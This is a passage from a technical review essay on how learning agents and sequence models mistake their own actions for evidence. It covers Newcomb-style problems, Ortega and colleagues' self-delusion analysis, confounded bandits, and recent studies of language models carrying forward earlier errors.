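A learner has to take that effect into account to reach the best policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for retraining towards stable policies that are not optimal, and calls for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one. Mandal reports that methods from 2025 reach it by adjusting the policy in the direction that increases its total reward, but need additional assumptions about the environment or the form of the policy. In the Newcomb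 case, a learner that raised p slightly and compared average reward over all rounds would find that it rose by $999,000 per unit of p (own calculation), and so would learn to one-box.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also compares whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. The agent considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy with the best worst case, instead of averaging over every uncertainty. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1. The predictor reads the agent's policy with an accuracy between 50% (guessing) and 100%. One-boxing is optimal when the accuracy is above 55%. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the infra-Bayesian agent one-boxed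 above that point and two-boxed below it.

Aryal and colleagues give this agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so it does not learn to one-box from experience. They present the result as a success for infra-Bayesian decision theory, but an ordinary agent that calculated the expected reward of each policy from the same information would make the same choices (own observation). The experiment shows the advantage of evaluating policies instead of acts, but does not test whether the agent could discover how the predictor works.

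In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) propose a broader test, using environments that can simulate the learner and base rewards on what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, so its average performance can measure that ability.

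Bell and colleagues mention another possible remedy but leave open how practical it is. The agent would learn a function that predicts expected reward from the policy itself, which in principle avoids the failures of learners that value actions. One difficulty is the number of policies. With two actions in each of ten states, a learner that values actions needs only 20 values, but there are 1,024 policies even if the agent never randomises (own calculation). To learn from a manageable number of trials, an agent that values policies would have to infer the value of most of them from the few it had tried.

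## Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

A trial-and-error learner collects its own records of what follows its actions, while many current systems start from records of what people did. A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item in recorded sequences. If the sequences record people's actions and what happened next, one can turn the model into an agent by having it carry out the actions it predicts. But those people may have known things that aren't in the records. When the model acts, it may then treat its own action as evidence of knowledge it doesn't have.

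*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion and traces the diagnosis to two 2010 papers by Ortega and Daniel Braun.

### The prize and the frog

In the toy problem, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. The prize's location is the hidden state, and the causal graph is the same as in the one-shot toxoplasmosis problem. A model learns from records that omit the hidden state. In these records, the expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize. The model's predictions are correct as long as the expert is the one acting.

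Now let the model choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it conditions on this pick, the probability that the prize is in box 1 becomes

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

because only an expert who knew that the prize was there would have opened box 1. The same happens with box 2, so the model expects the prize whichever box it picks. If it treats the pick as an intervention, the probability stays at one half.

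The mistake lowers the agent's average payoff if it can take a sure payment instead of picking a box (own example). Suppose the prize is worth 1, the frog 0 and the payment 0.8, and the demonstrators occasionally took the payment for no particular reason, so the model can estimate its value. An agent that conditions on its pick values either box at 1, refuses the payment and averages 0.5, whereas an agent that treats its pick as an intervention values either box at 0.5 and takes the payment.

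The error can occur even if only some of the demonstrators knew where the prize was. If a share k of them knew and the rest guessed, a recorded pick finds the prize with probability (1 + k)/2, so the agent refuses the 0.8 payment whenever k exceeds 0.6. The error is worse if demonstrators who don't know where the prize is sensibly take the payment instead of guessing. Even if only 1% know, everyone in the records who opens a box then finds the prize, so a planner that conditions on opening a box again expects 1 and refuses the payment. An agent that only imitated the demonstrators would take the payment 99% of the time (own calculation).

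### Failures that strengthen a belief

A few disappointments don't necessarily correct the error, as Ortega and colleagues show with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator doesn't know which arm is best. It predicts the expert's next pull from the history and carries out that prediction.

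The table shows how one pull changes the odds that the chosen arm, and not some particular other arm, is the best (own calculation).

| Result of the pull | Pull counted as evidence | Pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | multiplied by 18 | multiplied by 3 |
| No payout | multiplied by 2 | divided by 3 |

If the imitator conditions on its own pull of an arm, the odds that the arm is the best one double even when the pull yields no reward. The failure divides the odds by 3, but the pull multiplies them by 6, because an expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one.

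Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. Two of the three imitators that conditioned on their pulls settled on a wrong arm, and one of these pulled its arm 19 times for five payouts. All three imitators that treated their pulls as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best arm. Three runs are only an illustration, and these are more repetitive than expected from the stated probabilities. Even an imitator that was certain which arm was best would pull it only 60% of the time, so the longest streak, 18 pulls in a row, would have a probability of about one in 10,000 (own calculation).

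### What the remedy requires

The proposed remedy is to predict the expert's next action from past percepts and actions, treating the percepts as evidence and the actions as interventions. In practice the agent can use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hidden state at random according to its current beliefs and doing what the expert would do in that state.

The remedy, like any use of the do-operator, requires a causal graph. A sequence model that has learned only from records has none, so Ortega and colleagues propose training it to make the right predictions directly. The training needs an expert who knows the hidden state and is present while the agent acts. At each step, the agent predicts the expert's action and takes an action drawn from that prediction. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the training adjusts the prediction towards that answer. The history continues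 from the agent's action rather than the expert's. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model ends up with the same predictions as one that treats its past actions as interventions. In the prize problem, a model trained this way would learn from experience that its own picks succeed half of the time (own application).

No number of recorded demonstrations is enough on its own. If the agent opens box 1 and the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what the agent would have found. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 1 that time. Ortega and colleagues regard learning from demonstrations alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the experts knew. They add that the delusion matters little when the percepts already reveal most of the hidden state.

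### Evidential reasoning or the wrong model

Ortega and colleagues think conditioning is at fault here. An agent that doesn't know where the prize is learns nothing about its location by picking a box, so the agent's probability that the box holds the prize should not move from one half to one. The do-operator prevents this because it deletes exactly the factor in which the agent differs from the demonstrators.

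A defender of evidential decision theory can argue that the fault is in the model, not the theory. The deleted factor describes people who knew where the prize was. The agent doesn't know, so its own probability of picking box 1 is one half wherever the prize is. If it puts this probability into the model and conditions on its pick, it expects the prize with probability one half and takes the 0.8. Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent's model was accurate, but a model of how other people choose doesn't accurately describe this agent. Evidential decision theory also requires an agent to use all its evidence, which here includes the fact that nobody told it where the prize was.

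For this problem, the defender has the better case. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that conditions on taking one box expects to find a million, and it does 99% of the time. In the prize problem, an agent that conditions on its pick expects the prize but finds it only half of the time, so its forecast is false by anybody's standard. An evidential agent that was unsure whether it resembled the demonstrators could discover this. Suppose it gives probability 0.99 to the hypothesis that its picks find the prize 99% of the time, and 0.01 to the hypothesis that they find it half of the time. After two prizes and two frogs in separate games, it expects the prize with probability 0.57 and takes the payment (own example). The imitator at the slot machine could not recover in this way because none of its hypotheses allowed for its pulls coming from someone ignorant.

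The training method also supports the defender. The model that results from it still conditions on its own actions in the ordinary way, and it has no delusion, because its training histories now contain its own actions and their results. (Joint AIXI would have the same trouble as the imitator if its history began with another agent's records, until hypotheses that distinguished the two agents gained enough weight.)

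The causal remedy still has the practical advantage that a designer who knows the causal graph can apply it without knowing how the agent differs from the demonstrators. But the do-operator deletes the link between action and hidden state even when that link holds for the agent itself, and so may discard useful information.

### When an inclination is useful evidence

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino where this happens. (A bandit problem is one of choosing repeatedly between slot machines, and a confounder is a hidden factor that influences both the choice and the payout.) The casino has found that it can predict which of two machines a gambler will play from whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The gamblers don't know this. The machines sense both factors and adjust their payouts. The table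 gives the probability of winning, with an asterisk on the machine the gambler is inclined to play.

| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

The four situations are equally likely. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so inspectors test the machines by assigning players to them at random. These players win exactly 30% of the time on either machine, and the casino passes. A gambler who always went against their inclination would win 45% of the time (own calculation).

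Standard learning methods for such problems don't find this strategy because they estimate what each machine pays regardless of the gambler's inclination, and by that measure the machines are equal. Bareinboim and colleagues propose that the agent notice which machine it is about to play and ask what each machine would pay an agent with that inclination. The agent treats its inclination as evidence and its final choice as an intervention. To learn these payouts, one can interrupt the agent just before it acts, record what it was going to do, and choose a machine at random.

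They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds each and measured regret, meaning the reward lost compared with a player who could see both hidden factors. They also tested a second set of payouts, in which machine 1 looks better in the records of gamblers who follow their inclination (a win rate of 40% against 15%), but machine 2 looks slightly better in a randomised test (37.5% against 35%). Going against the inclination is again the best strategy, and wins 45% of the time (own calculation).

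| Version of Thompson sampling | Regret in the casino | Regret in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Treats the inclination as an observation | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Also starts from the records of gamblers who followed theirs | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The first figure is what we would expect if the agent learned nothing, since 1,000 × (0.45 − 0.30) = 150 (own calculation). The last method also favours whichever machine currently looks better, so the records may not explain all of its advantage. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017) further develop ways of combining recorded and experimental data in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*.

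The casino example doesn't show whether evidential or causal theory is better. Once an agent has noted its inclination, its final choice gives no further information about the hidden factors, so conditioning and intervening give the same values, and both kinds of agent go against the inclination. Both do badly if they don't note it. An evidential agent that identifies its choice with its inclination assigns each machine a value of 0.15, and a causal agent that ignores its inclination assigns each a value of 0.30 (own observation).

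The gambler's inclination is informative because being drunk helps to cause it. In the prize problem, the demonstrators chose based on what they knew, but the model's choices are not caused by anything about the prize. An agent that learned from others therefore has to find out which of its tendencies respond to its own situation and which it merely copied (own observation).

### Retraining on the model's own actions

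*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that is asked about a research paper, doesn't know who wrote it, and guesses "Maxwell". In human writing, people who name an author usually know who it is. So when the model predicts what comes next, it treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and repeats the claim with more confidence.

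Douglas and colleagues tested the delusion directly with a much smaller model, a three-layer transformer that learned to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had a new secret setting each time. The experts in the training data knew the full code. The model could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the rest, and when it flipped one of the last five switches, it tended to treat the new setting as correct. They then retrained the model on its own games, labelled with their actual results. Their measure of delusion, which compares the model's forecast of success with the truth, fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773. If the true result is certain, these figures correspond to giving it a probability of 0.25 and 0.84 (own calculation). The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had to guess the five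 secret settings.

Correcting a forecast of success requires only the actual results. Ortega and colleagues claim that an expert must be present, but they wanted the agent to learn how the expert would act after the agent's own mistakes. Retraining without the actual results can do harm. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model trained on a large body of its own text will only confirm its delusions.

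A model that can't tell its own games from the experts' games learns an average of the two. In the prize problem with the sure payment, such a model would take the 0.8 only if more than 40% of the records were its own (own calculation).

Douglas and colleagues find that retraining also helps with a related error, in which a model predicts that it will follow up its actions as badly as the people in its records did. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds win for certain, a heart at the start wins half of the time, and anything else loses. Only a third of random players who win start with a diamond, so a model that imitates winners starts with a diamond a third of the time. Once it has done so, it always plays the other two diamonds. Retraining it repeatedly on its own winning games raises the probability of starting with a diamond to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5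 and eventually towards 1 (own calculation). They prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in finite problems where the player sees the full state, provided that the original policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

### Measurements in language models

Studies of language models from 2025 and 2026 measure only related effects, because their tasks do not involve recorded actors who know things the model doesn't. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as that share rose, including in larger models. This resembles self-delusion if the author's competence is treated as the hidden state. In human writing, earlier mistakes are a sign of a careless author,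 so a model that predicts what comes next should predict more mistakes. Here the experimenters had inserted the mistakes, so they were not evidence of the model's own ability (own observation).

Errors also persist in harder tasks. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. New attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors, even when the model had correctly judged the earlier attempt to be wrong. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), a model's accuracy on a problem without earlier errors sometimes poorly predicted its accuracy after two errors. The correlation between the two was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

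To isolate the effect of a single answer, Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put "Yes" or "No" into the model's own turn after a question such as whether chess is a sport, then measured how this shifted its answer to another question about chess. All 22 models showed the effect, including those with further training as assistants. Removing one direction from the models' internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the effect. The shift is not necessarily an error, because in the main version of the experiment the model plays a randomly chosen adult in a survey, and a real person's first answer is good evidence about their second (own observation).

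It is not clear from these studies whether training language models on their own actions stops earlier errors from harming later answers. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models had learned partly from rewards for their own attempts, which may have made them aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations. But their earlier reasoning was also missing from the context, and deleting the history helped other models too. Cheng and colleagues found that more training reduced the harm from failed attempts without eliminating it.

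A model can correct for its own actions only if something distinguishes them from the actions of others. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that models given further training as assistants were much less uncertain about the next word when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. A model without this training showed no such gap. Training on examples written by others was enough to produce it. However, recognising their own text does not mean that the models treat it correctly, because a model that mistook its own guess for knowledge would also become more certain after making it (own observation).
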